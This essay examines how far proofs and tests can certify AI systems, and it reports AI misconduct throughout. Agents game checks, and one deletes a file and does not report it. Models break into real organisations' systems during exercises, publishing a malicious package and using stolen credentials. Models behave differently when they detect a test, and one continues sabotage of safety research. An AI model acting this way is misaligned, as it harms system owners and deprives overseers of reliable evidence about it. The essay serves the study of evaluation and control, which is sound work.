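General-purpose verifiers use no information about how a network solves its task. A proof that uses this information might be much shorter. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues tested this idea in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), using small transformers that find the largest of several numbers.

With four numbers from 0 to 63, there are 64⁴ possible inputs, or about 17 million. Running the network on all of them gives its exact accuracy, but each additional number would multiply the work by 64. The researchers had worked out that the network gives more attention to larger numbers and then copies the number that receives the most attention. A proof can follow the same two steps, first calculating how much attention the largest number is sure to receive, and then how far the others could distort the answer.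 This requires far fewer calculations than trying every input, and it gives a guaranteed minimum for the network's accuracy.

The researchers wrote 102 proof strategies and tried them on networks from 151 training runs. Shorter proofs usually gave weaker guarantees, but proofs based on explanations that matched the network more closely gave stronger ones. The main obstacle was noise, small irregularities in the weights that serve no purpose and in practice mostly cancel out. A short proof cannot account for each one separately, so it has to assume that they all push the answer in the wrong direction. In a larger network, this assumption would soon make the guarantee worthless.

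Later work extended the approach to other small networks. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied networks that use the Pizza method to add on a clock face. They found that one layer approximates the area under a curve by adding up rectangles, one for each neuron, and used this to bound what the layer does. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) studied networks that combine two rearrangements of five objects, a task with 14,400 possible inputs. Their proof took a third of the time needed to try every input, and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks they trained. Its failure on the rest may mean that the explanation it was based on doesn't describe those networks well.

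Each of these tasks has a right answer that a one-line program can compute. An explanation of how a chatbot handles medical questions would not yield a proof of the chatbot's accuracy without a formal definition of a correct answer.

### Guaranteed safe AI

A robustness proof is about a network's outputs, whereas people mostly care about what happens after a system acts. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), propose a framework with three parts:

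- a *world model*, which describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world
- a *safety specification*, which defines which effects are acceptable
- a *verifier*, which produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification, if the world model is right

The guarantee can be probabilistic, such as a limit on the chance of an accident in a year. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency set aside £59 million for a programme along these lines, with Dalrymple as its director.

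By 2026 researchers could do this on a small scale. Sasaki and colleagues (2026) describe a competition in which tools verify a neural controller together with a model of the machine it controls. In one example from the 2025 competition, a network steers a taxiing aircraft using camera images. A second network generates the image the camera would capture, given the aircraft's position and heading and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. Several tools settled all 60 claims about the combined system, of which 59 were true.

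Those proofs cover only the scenes that the second network can draw. If it never learned to draw snow, they don't cover a snowy taxiway. In another problem, a small network trained to imitate a drone's motion replaces the drone, so the proof applies to that network and not to the drone itself. Bremner and colleagues describe a similar difficulty with an earlier ethical robot. A model of the robot on a grid of 25 squares gave probabilities very different from those seen in experiments.

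Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), argues that this problem will make the programme fail for the most serious threats. A proof is about symbols and applies to the world only as far as the symbols describe it. Nobody has a model of the human body, let alone of a society, that is good enough to prove that a new molecule or a persuasive message will do no harm. Dickson also doubts that anyone could measure the present state of such systems precisely enough to use such a model.

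The objection is strong for an AI that may do anything, but weaker for one that controls a power grid or an insulin pump, where engineers already rely on models and know a good deal about their errors. Engineers can also make a model cautious by allowing for more possibilities than will ever occur. Bremner and colleagues also mention a monitor that runs alongside the robot and detects when the world departs from the assumptions in the proof. The monitor can alert the operator that the guarantee no longer applies, though the alert may be too late to prevent the harm.

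### What better provers leave unsolved

AI systems now write machine-checked proofs readily, so of the three parts of the framework, the verifier has benefited most from recent progress.

Even a perfect prover cannot find a short proof if none exists. In the networks that encode logic puzzles, proving that there is no counterexample means proving that the puzzle has no solution. Most computer scientists believe that for some puzzles every such proof is enormously long. Proofs about a large trained network may be just as long because its weights are irregular. A developer can sometimes avoid this problem by asking the AI for an ordinary program with a proof attached, instead of verifying a trained network afterwards, but no one knows how to write an ordinary program that does everything a chatbot does.

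The specification is a separate problem, and it can be wrong even for a tiny system. Dennis and Fisher describe a smart home that follows the principle of double effect, a rule from Catholic theology that forbids, among other things, using a bad effect as the means to a good one. The designers gave the safety of the occupants a value of +10 and having the lights on a value of −1, because lights use electricity. They expected the house to turn on the lights and evacuate everyone if there was a fire at night. But people needed the lights on to see their way out, which made a bad effect the means to a good one, so the house did not evacuate them.

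The program had applied the rule correctly, so a proof that it did would have been valid, even though the occupants were left in a burning house. Dennis and Fisher think that many people could have reviewed and approved the model without noticing the problem. They recommend also proving that a system does the right thing in particular scenarios, for example that it evacuates in any fire, by day or by night. Such proofs catch mistakes only in scenarios that someone has thought of. The smart home's developers could not at first agree on how to correct it.

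Writing the formula can also introduce errors. In the published paper by Bremner and colleagues, the formulas for Asimov's first and second laws cannot both be right, because the symbol that compares how safe two options are for the human would have to mean "safer" in one formula and "less safe" in the other. The mistake is probably only in the printed version, since the module would have failed a check against the wrong formula. But a reader who relied on the printed formulas would still misunderstand what the researchers had proved.

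*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) formally defines harm, roughly as causing someone an outcome worse than a default. To apply the definition, someone has to specify the causes at work, the value of each outcome and the default. The smart home shows how easily a reasonable-looking value can lead to disaster, and people also disagree about these values. *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation of Risk-Based Ethical Decision Making Models* (2025) mentions an "ethical Turing test", which compares a machine's choices with those of an ethicist facing the same dilemmas. The test could reveal errors in a specification, but it covers finitely many dilemmas and its result depends on which ethicist takes part.

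A narrower requirement avoids much of this difficulty. The makers of a delivery robot could prove that it never exceeds walking pace. The proof would need a model of the robot's motors and wheels, but no definition of harm. The makers could then certify only that the robot keeps to this speed limit, not that it is harmless.

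## How much can a finite set of tests show?

Nobody has proved much about the AI systems that most people use, so anyone who certifies one has to rely mainly on test results. Suppose for now that a system behaves the same way whether or not anyone is testing it. If it passes every test, the results can support an upper limit on how often it fails, but usually not the claim that it never fails.

### The 3/n bound

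If an examiner draws n test inputs at random and the system fails on each with probability p, the system fails at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ and passes every test with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Butler and Finelli (1993) use the first formula to model software failures in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*.

1. Find the failure rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance: (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.
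2. Take natural logarithms of both sides: n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3.
3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p. So np ≈ 3, and p ≈ 3/n.

A system with a failure rate above 3/n has less than a 5% chance of passing all n tests. If a system passes them all, statisticians therefore say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below 3/n. After 300 tests without a failure, for example, the upper limit is 1%.

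The 95% confidence level applies to the method, not to the particular system. If a thousand developers each submitted a system with a failure rate just above 3/n, about fifty would pass, and all fifty certificates would be wrong.

To support a claim that a system's failure rate is below one in a million, an examiner needs about three million tests without a failure. At that rate, a system used a billion times a day could still fail a thousand times a day. Lowering the limit to one failure a day would take three billion tests without a failure. If one of n tests fails, the upper limit on the failure rate rises to about 4.7/n. If the developer then repairs the fault, the earlier tests no longer count because they were run on a different machine.

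### When the bound does not hold

The calculation assumes that the tests are independent, that their inputs resemble those in use, and that the examiner recognises every failure.

Tests are not independent if they share something that affects the result. Suppose three million tests consist of 3,000 prompts with 1,000 replies to each, and some prompts make the system fail every time. The examiner has drawn only 3,000 prompts, so a clean record shows only that at most one prompt in 1,000 is bad. AI agents that work together can also influence one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) measured how often agents cheated to pass an automated check. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. One such network does not count as 256 independent tests, and testing each agent alone would miss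 much of the cheating.

If no input is more than ten times as common in use as in the tests, the limit on the failure rate rises to at most 30/n. But a user who is looking for a failure may send an input that random testing would almost never include. Behaviour can also change with the difficulty of the task and the wording of the prompt. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* found that models that almost never cheated on standard tasks cheated more often on harder versions. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models a set of hacking exercises and found that the cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5% when the prompt forbade cheating in the strictest terms, although four models cheated more under the stricter prompts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

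If a judge misses half of all failures, whatever their kind, the limit doubles to 6/n. If the judge never recognises some kind of failure, no number of tests can establish a limit on how often it happens. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) reports that both people and language models can be unreliable at detecting cheating. It therefore plants opportunities to cheat, so that a program can detect when an agent uses one, but this does not help with cheats that nobody planted. The US standards agency, NIST, used an automated tool to search old test logs for cheating and had people confirm each case the tool reported. NIST warns that the tool may have missed other cases, so the true rate in those logs could be higher.

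### Failures too rare to test for

Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, asked whether testing could establish the reliability that aircraft need. They considered a system whose probability of failure during a ten-hour mission is at most one in a billion. A single copy would run for about ten billion hours, or more than a million years, on average before failing. With 10,000 copies running together, the first failure would take an average of 114 years. By the 3/n rule, the copies would have to run without failures for three times as long to demonstrate this reliability.

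One possible way around this problem is to extrapolate from the progress developers make as they remove bugs. In one program, the failure rate fell from 98% of inputs after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the developers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the aircraft standard at ten inputs a second. Finding the last of these would take about 340,000 years on average.

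One way to try to reduce the testing needed is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority output. If each version fails independently on one input in a million, two or more will fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But separate teams can make mistakes that show up on the same inputs. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson with 27 versions and a million inputs, joint failures were much more common than independence would predict. Butler and Finelli point out that showing joint failures to be rare enough would take as much testing as a single program would.

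Testing is more practical for systems that rarely make decisions. If a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli's million years of testing fall to 16 days. This could help with an AI that makes a few major decisions a year, if someone can supply realistic cases and judge the answers quickly enough.

Safety engineers still use statistical testing for less extreme requirements. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the international standard IEC 61508 highly recommends it for validating the most safety-critical systems, but acknowledges how difficult it is to demonstrate ultra-high reliability this way.

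### Forecasting rare behaviour

The 3/n rule uses only whether each test passed or failed. Testers can get more information from a language model because it chooses its words partly at random. A model that refuses a dangerous request might comply once in a million attempts, and a tester can estimate that probability even if the model has refused every time so far.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls this the query's *elicitation probability*. It found that the highest elicitation probability in a set of queries grows predictably with the size of the set. Suppose the riskiest of 100 queries has a probability of 10⁻⁶, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. The method assumes it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase in queries, to about 2.7 for 10,000 queries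 and 1.8 for 100,000. The riskiest of 100,000 queries would then elicit the behaviour about once in 60 attempts. In practice, the researchers fit the trend to the ten riskiest queries in the test set.

They tried this on requests for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk of the riskiest query among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. Across their tests of this kind, the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a standard curve to all the queries, underestimated it 72% of the time. For most of these tests, they calculated the probability of one specific harmful answer, which takes much less computation than sampling replies but leaves out other wordings of the same instructions.

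A developer could use such a forecast to find and fix a weakness before release, but the forecast is not a guarantee. Jones and colleagues tested forecasts only up to a thousand times the size of the test set, and forecasts for a model with billions of users may need to extrapolate further. They also drew the later queries from the same source as the test queries, whereas attackers adapt their queries to a model's answers.

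*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions (2026)* studies a single query more closely. It uses *importance sampling*, in which the tester first makes a version of the model that gives harmful answers more often. The tester samples replies from this version, then weights each one by how much more or less likely the original model is to produce it. With 500 samples, the method can estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000. Ordinary sampling would need 10,000 replies to see one such harmful answer on average, and 500 replies with no harmful answers would only support an upper limit of 0.6% on the probability of harm. But the tester must be able to alter the model and calculate the probability of its outputs, which someone with only a chat window cannot do.

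*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment (2026)* makes test inputs more like those in use by having a new model continue conversations that began with other models. For kinds of misbehaviour whose rate changed by at least half after release, the simulations predicted the direction of change correctly 92% of the time. They were less useful where rates changed little, and for six of nine such kinds the previous model's rate was at least as good a forecast.

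### What a limit on the number of states adds

Sometimes one fact about a machine's structure allows a finite set of tests to settle its behaviour on every input.

A *finite-state machine* has a fixed number of states and no other memory. After each input, it gives an output and either changes state or stays in the same one. In *Gedanken-experiments on Sequential Machines*, Edward Moore (1956) proved that no finite experiment can identify an unknown machine of this kind without a known limit on its number of states. For any such experiment on any machine, some other machine would give the same results but behave differently later.

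M. P. Vasilevskii in 1973 and Tsun Chow in 1978 showed that a finite set of tests can prove that a machine behaves exactly as specified if the examiner knows an upper limit on its number of states. Their method for constructing the tests assumes that the machine is deterministic and that the examiner can reset it before each test.

Consider a lamp with two inputs, *press* and *look*. It starts off. Pressing the button always produces a click and should switch the lamp from off to on or from on to off. Looking should report "off" or "on" without changing anything. If the device has at most two states, three tests are enough:

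1. Look, look. The outputs should be off, off.
2. Press, look, look. The outputs should be click, on, on.
3. Press, press, look. The outputs should be click, click, off.

Suppose the device passes. It reports "off" at the start and "on" after a press, so these must be its two states. The repeated looks in tests 1 and 2 show that looking changes neither state. Test 2 also shows that pressing turns the lamp on, and test 3 shows that pressing again turns it off. The examiner now knows what each input does in each state, and can work out the device's response to any sequence of inputs, however long.

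A device with three states could pass all three tests and still be faulty. Suppose the lamp burns out the first time someone switches it off. It then stays off forever. None of the tests reveals this, because none includes a third press. If the examiner allows for one extra state, the method requires six tests. One of them (press, press, press, look) catches the fault.

Each additional state doubles the number of tests:

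| Extra states allowed | Tests needed by the method |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3 |
| 1 | 6 |
| 10 | 3,072 |
| 20 | about 3.1 million |
| 100 | about 4 × 10³⁰ |

If the limit on extra states is twenty, the lamp needs about as many tests as it takes to show that a failure rate is below one in a million. But passing them all would prove that the lamp never fails, because the tests cover every possible fault within that limit on states. The examiner therefore does not have to assume that the tests resemble normal use.

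No method can avoid the exponential growth. With e extra states, a faulty lamp can give a wrong output at the end of one secret sequence of e presses and looks, and work perfectly otherwise. There are 2ᵉ possible sequences, and each test can try only one of them from the start. The method uses 3 × 2ᵉ tests, so it is within a factor of three of the minimum. For a machine with k possible inputs, the number of tests grows as kᵉ.

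Tests alone cannot establish the maximum number of states. The examiner has to work it out from the machine's design, for example from the size of its memory. A device with b bits of memory has at most 2ᵇ states, so even ten bytes allow about 10²⁴. The method is therefore practical for a small controller, such as a lift's door mechanism, but not for most software. A chatbot's state has to include the conversation so far, and the number of possible conversations is far too large.

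### What a measured cheating rate supports

In December 2026 the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety tests. It includes a benchmark of how often AI agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one example, in which an agent asked to free up storage space deleted a file that another team was still using and did not report it.

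The benchmark has 25 scenarios, and Gray Swan runs each version of a scenario five times. A model's cheating rate is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged across the scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate of the 20 models, 0.8%. Gemini 4 Neon had 8.0%, Grok 4.7 had 50.9%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest, 62.8%.

Gray Swan judged GPT-6.2 Astra to have cheated in 0.8% of its runs, averaged equally over these 25 scenarios and under Gray Swan's test conditions. This does not show that the agent cheats in 0.8% of the tasks people give it, because Gray Swan's researchers wrote the scenarios rather than drawing them at random from people's work. They also keep the scenarios private so that developers cannot train on them, which makes it harder for a buyer to judge how closely the scenarios resemble the buyer's own tasks.

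Rerunning a scenario shows how consistently an agent behaves in it, but adds little information about other scenarios. Even if the 25 scenarios were a random sample of a company's tasks and the agent never cheated, the company could conclude with 95% confidence only that the agent would cheat in fewer than about 11% of its tasks.

The rates are more useful for comparing models on the same scenarios. The gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and Grok 4.7 is too large to be due to chance, but smaller gaps may be chance results. Faisal reports a rate of 4.1% for Claude Opus 5.5, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%, which almost reaches Gemini 4 Neon's 8.0%. One confirmed case is enough to refute a certificate that a model never cheats, and even GPT-6.2 Astra's rate is above zero.

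## What if the machine can tell that it is being tested?

The 3/n rule works only if a system treats a test input as it would treat the same input in use. *Evaluation awareness* means that a system's behaviour depends on signs that it is being tested. If a system behaves this way, a long record without failures bounds only its failure rate in tests. More tests of the same kind tighten that bound but don't extend it to use.

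*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) simulates two programs that steer an agent past lava. In the tests, every bridge has blue guardrails, but in use only half do. The first program always takes a safe path. The second takes the safe path when it detects enough guardrails and otherwise takes a shortcut. In 100,000 test runs each, the first program failed nine times and the second eight times. From that record, an examiner could conclude with 95% confidence that the second program fails in fewer than 0.015% of runs. In use, it failed in 48% of runs, compared with 0.024% for the first.

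The second program's behaviour depends on guardrails, which are more common in tests than in use, but the program has no concept of a test.

### What the results leave open

Santos-Grueiro treats a system's alignment as a hidden hypothesis about how it would act in every possible situation. The examiner sees only the records a test produces. The *indistinguishability set* contains all the hypotheses that would produce the same records with the same probabilities. The hidden hypothesis is *identifiable* from the test only if this set has one member.

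Theorem 1 makes three assumptions:

1. The examiner observes behaviour in only finitely many possible interactions.
2. A system may act on a signal that is correlated with testing.
3. Two different hypotheses lead to the same actions in every interaction that the test can reach, and to different actions elsewhere.

According to the theorem, no such test can distinguish these two hypotheses. The probability of any test record is a product of the probabilities of the examiner's inputs and the system's actions, which are the same under both hypotheses.

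The conclusion follows almost entirely from the third assumption, because a test cannot distinguish two systems that act identically throughout it. The proof does not need the second assumption, since two systems that ignore every sign of testing can still differ on inputs that nobody tried. Santos-Grueiro calls the theorem illustrative and does not present it as a universal impossibility result. Evaluation awareness still makes the problem worse. An examiner can normally expose a common failure by drawing test inputs at random from those in use, but this may not work if something else about the test reveals to the system that it is being tested.

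A second result limits how far behaviour can differ:

difference in behaviour ≤ √(2 × information leaked)

The difference is the largest change in the probability of any action or group of actions between testing and use. The information is how much the system's observations reveal about whether it is being tested, assuming that testing and use are equally likely beforehand. It is measured in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

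If the setting gives a system 0.005 nats of information about whether it is being tested, its rates of misbehaviour in tests and in use can differ by at most √0.01, or 0.1. A system that misbehaved in 1% of tests could then misbehave in at most 11% of uses. A signal that correctly indicates test or use 55% of the time provides about this much information. A system that misbehaves exactly when such a signal indicates use will misbehave in 45% of tests and 55% of uses, which is the largest difference the bound allows.

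The bound stops being useful at 0.5 nats, where it allows a difference of 1. It is also hard to apply, because an examiner who finds no sign of testing has not ruled out that a better detector would find one.

To show that a language model can contain such a switch, Santos-Grueiro trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from Meta, to answer "refuse" when its instructions announced a test and "comply" when they announced ordinary use. With the original announcements, it did so on every unseen prompt. An examiner who always used the same test announcement would have seen only refusals. When Santos-Grueiro reworded the announcements, the model gave the intended answer in only 15.9% of 2,880 cases. It gave neither answer in two-thirds of the cases and answered "comply" only once. The model had learned to respond to particular wording, so an examiner who varied it would have noticed that something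 was wrong.

### A robot that waits for the verdict

The examiner in Santos-Grueiro's theorem sees only behaviour. Wiedermann and van Leeuwen, who proved the version of Rice's theorem for robots, allow the examiner much more in their Theorem 2. This examiner can read the robot's complete program, choose every situation in the test, and use any method, even one that no algorithm could carry out. The examiner must answer yes or no after a finite time, and the robot can detect the answer.

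Take the trait "never injures anyone":

1. Build a robot that stands idle unless an examiner answers "yes". After a "yes", it behaves like a robot that injures people.
2. If the examiner answers "yes", the robot goes on to injure someone, so the answer is wrong.
3. If the examiner answers "no", the robot stays idle. This does not yet make the answer wrong. The robot has the trait only if it is harmless in every possible run, and a different test session might have ended in "yes".
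4. Wiedermann and van Leeuwen therefore add a consistency condition. An examiner who answers "no" after one session must answer "no" after every other session that they could have chosen. No session then ends in "yes", the robot never injures anyone, and "no" is wrong too.

They call this condition "quite strong", and ordinary testing does not meet it, because a tester may find a fault in one session and miss it in the next. But an examiner who was always right would meet it, since a robot either has the trait or lacks it. The theorem therefore rules out an examiner who is always right, but not one who is usually right.

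The proof covers every non-trivial trait that meets the regularity condition in the paper's version of Rice's theorem, even for robots with limited memory. But in the example, releasing a robot that injures people after a wrong "yes" is much worse than leaving a safe robot idle after a wrong "no". A sound but incomplete examiner makes only the second mistake.

The contradiction also disappears if the robot cannot tell whether it has passed. That may be difficult to ensure for a commercial system, because being in public use is a sign of having passed.

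### How often models recognise tests

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 language models recognise tests by asking them about 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use. One question was whether the output was likely to go to a user or to an evaluator. They calculated the probability that a model would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random transcript from real use. Guessing would give 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of three companies did better than its predecessors. A system that acted on signs as informative as those behind the top score could show some behaviour more than 50 percentage points more often in real use than in tests.

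The scores depend partly on the method. Changing the set of questions altered a model's score by up to 0.08, more than half the gap between the best and worst models. The style of the transcripts also affects the scores. All six models in one comparison rated conversations with Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use. Li and colleagues also assume that the models answer honestly, which nobody has tested.

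Another way is to count how often a model mentions testing without being asked. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which models worked as research assistants inside a simulated AI company and had opportunities to sabotage safety research. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 36.3% of cases when it reasoned before acting, and in 26.5% when it did not. For a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, the figures were 17.1% and 12.7%.

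These rates are specific to the model and the set of tests. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that in a different set of audits, Sonnet 4.5 mentioned testing 10 to 15% of the time, up from 1 to 3% for earlier models. Li and colleagues report that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, saw Claude 3.7 Sonnet reason about being tested in up to a third of runs in one type of test.

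A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites results from the UK institute for Claude Opus 4.6. The model correctly identified tests 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, but mentioned them in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) reports almost no correlation between internal signs of recognition and mentions of testing in six open models. Discarding the runs in which a model mentions a test therefore does not make its remaining results trustworthy.

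In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained coding models to use a certain programming style more often in tests than in use. One model still showed this difference after they removed every detected mention of testing from its reasoning.

### Does recognition change behaviour?

Souly and colleagues found no confirmed sabotage in the four models they tested. Models that mentioned a possible test often carried on with the task and later reasoned as if the situation were real. In later tests, UK AISI again saw no unprompted sabotage, but Claude Mythos Preview continued sabotage attempts that were already under way 7% of the time.

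Other evidence suggests that recognition can matter a great deal, and that its effect depends on what the model takes the test to be about. Zhuang and Aranguri (2026), in *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, gave the open model Qwen3-32B 55 harmful requests that often led it to mention testing. They collected 500 replies to each and sorted them by what the model had written in its reasoning:

| What the reasoning mentioned | Share of replies that refused |
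|---|---|
| No test | 34.7% |
| A test of the model's abilities | 42.6% |
| A test of the model's safety | 79.8% |

An examiner who looked only at the last group would greatly overestimate how often the model refuses. But the table does not prove that suspecting a safety test causes refusals, because the most obviously harmful requests may prompt both the suspicion and the refusal. To check, Zhuang and Aranguri inserted a sentence about testing into reasoning that had not mentioned it. The refusal rate differed by 21.9 percentage points depending on whether the sentence was about following complex instructions or about the ability to refuse. This supports a causal effect, though the paper is inconsistent about the direction of that effect.

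*Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* reports that suppressing internal features associated with test recognition increased misaligned behaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Heidari and colleagues mention that an outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model referred to testing so often.

Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse. Abdelnabi and Salem, in *Do LLMs Comply Differently During Tests?*, point out that a model may comply more readily with harmful requests when there seem to be no consequences. Tests would then make the model look more dangerous than it is in normal use. But the same tendency could cause damage if the model mistook a real situation for a test.

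### Tests that reached real systems

Anthropic regularly tests how well its models can attack computer systems. In one type of exercise, a model must break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve hidden text. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed in July that models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during these exercises. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them with access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published in September, added a fourth incident and examined the first three in depth.

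Anthropic was most concerned by Claude Mythos 5, which published a malicious package on PyPI, the main public repository for Python software. Fifteen real systems installed the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Early in the run, it had written that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but it then concluded that the internet it could reach was simulated, and continued.

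Of the other two models, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. The other, an internal research model, stopped its attack once it concluded that the target was real, but it usually kept going when Anthropic reran parts of that attack.

In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had believed that the real systems were simulated. In September, it said it should not have made such strong claims based only on what the models said they believed. Its researchers had shown separate copies of Mythos 5 the evidence from the run, one piece at a time, and the copies judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly described the evidence that way in only about 1% of its steps. Anthropic concluded that the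 model had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that favoured continuing.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions in a test where the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given it internet access. OpenAI's models had instead broken out of an isolated test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

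Anthropic's pre-release tests had not revealed misbehaviour this severe. None of its cybersecurity exercises had combined mixed signs of simulation and reality with a task that had no permitted solution. Anthropic has since built a simulated version of the PyPI scenario, in which Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly this time, that their environment was simulated. The results therefore do not show how often those models would attack a system that they recognised as real.

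### More realistic tests and monitoring in use

One response is to make tests harder to recognise. Souly and colleagues built a simulated version of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, with realistic tools and instructions. When models compared simulated and real sessions of ordinary coding work, most did no better than chance at picking out the simulation, and the best was right 62% of the time. In sabotage scenarios, however, the models could still recognise the tests, often because the stakes were unusually high. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* likewise found that recognition depended on how plausible the task was rather than how realistic the scenario looked. Making the simulated files and users more convincing will therefore not remove clues in the task itself.

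Souly and colleagues argue that such a clue may do little harm. If the same high-stakes task came up in use, the model would have the same suspicion, so the test would still represent its behaviour. An examiner should therefore apply Santos-Grueiro's bound to each task separately, considering how much the setting reveals about whether that particular task is a test.

Ivanov has published alignment tests that he describes as indistinguishable from real use. He considers it acceptable if models start to suspect during real use that they are being tested. Test results would then at least be evidence of how models behave outside tests. The Anthropic incidents are a reason to be more cautious, because a model that treats real systems as part of an exercise can harm their owners.

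Monitoring a system in use avoids the need to imitate real conditions. If a monitor covers all use, the system has no unobserved period in which to behave differently, and the statistical limits from the previous section apply to the monitoring record. Those limits cover only failures that the monitor can detect, though, and the record cannot support a certificate before release. Anthropic checked whether its monitors would have caught the three main incidents. Its new live monitors, which can block an action, reliably caught this kind of behaviour. A separate set, which checks the model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning described the environment as simulated.

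A model may also recognise tests and behave the same way regardless. Li and colleagues measure only the ability to recognise tests, and Santos-Grueiro's bound gives only the largest difference that this ability could produce. An examiner can find out whether a model's conduct depends on recognition by keeping the task the same and changing the signs of testing. Anthropic did this with Mythos 5 just as the model was about to commit to the PyPI plan. Adding evidence that the internet was real raised the share of reruns in which the model acknowledged that it might be real from about 11% to 88%. The model still acted outside the exercise in about 45% of reruns, with or without the added evidence. Only an unambiguous statement that it had reached a live machine on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by its original route, and even then it looked for a simulated way to do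 so in 22% of reruns.

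## Would complete knowledge of behaviour reveal a machine's goals?

Kant's shopkeeper, who charges fair prices because honesty is good for business, raised the question of whether complete knowledge of behaviour would reveal someone's reasons. Even an examiner who had a machine's complete input-output function could not determine its goals without assuming something about how it turns them into actions. The examiner could, however, extract information about how the machine's environment works from its behaviour alone, because a machine that succeeds at a wide enough range of tasks must carry that information.

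### Many goals fit the same behaviour

Researchers usually represent a goal as a *reward function*, which assigns a number to each action in each situation. A *policy* is a rule that gives the machine's action in every situation. *Inverse reinforcement learning* infers a reward function from a policy. Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) describes all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal, and identifies degenerate solutions as a key problem. For example, a reward function that assigns zero to every action makes every policy optimal, so it fits any behaviour.

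This ambiguity exists even if the machine always chooses perfectly. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) showed in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that it gets worse if the examiner doesn't know how well the machine chooses. They were interested in human preferences, but their argument applies to any agent. They call the process that turns a reward function into a policy a *planner*. To explain a policy π, an observer needs a planner p and a reward function R such that p(R) = π.

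Take a machine that always picks A over B. At least three explanations fit:

| Explanation | Reward for A | Reward for B | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 1 | 0 | Picks the highest reward |
| Anti-rational | −1 | 0 | Picks the lowest reward |
| Habit | 0 | 0 | Picks A whatever the rewards |

All three predict the same choice every time. Adding options does not help to tell them apart. If the machine also picks B over C and A over C, its choices fit a rational machine with rewards of 2, 1 and 0 for A, B and C, but also an anti-rational one with rewards of −2, −1 and 0. The same construction works for any policy, however complicated. In fact, every reward function fits every policy, because the planner might ignore the rewards.

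A shopkeeper who never cheats anyone might therefore value honesty, act from habit, or want to cheat but always go about it in exactly the wrong way. His conduct does not rule out the last explanation, which sounds absurd only because we assume that people are fairly good at getting what they want.

The ambiguity can cause losses when someone tries to act on another agent's goals. Suppose a helper has to choose between A and B for someone and has no idea which they prefer. The helper can do no better than toss a coin, which on average loses half of what is at stake. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general theorem that, whatever policy the helper follows, there is some reward function under which it loses at least half as much as the worst possible policy could.

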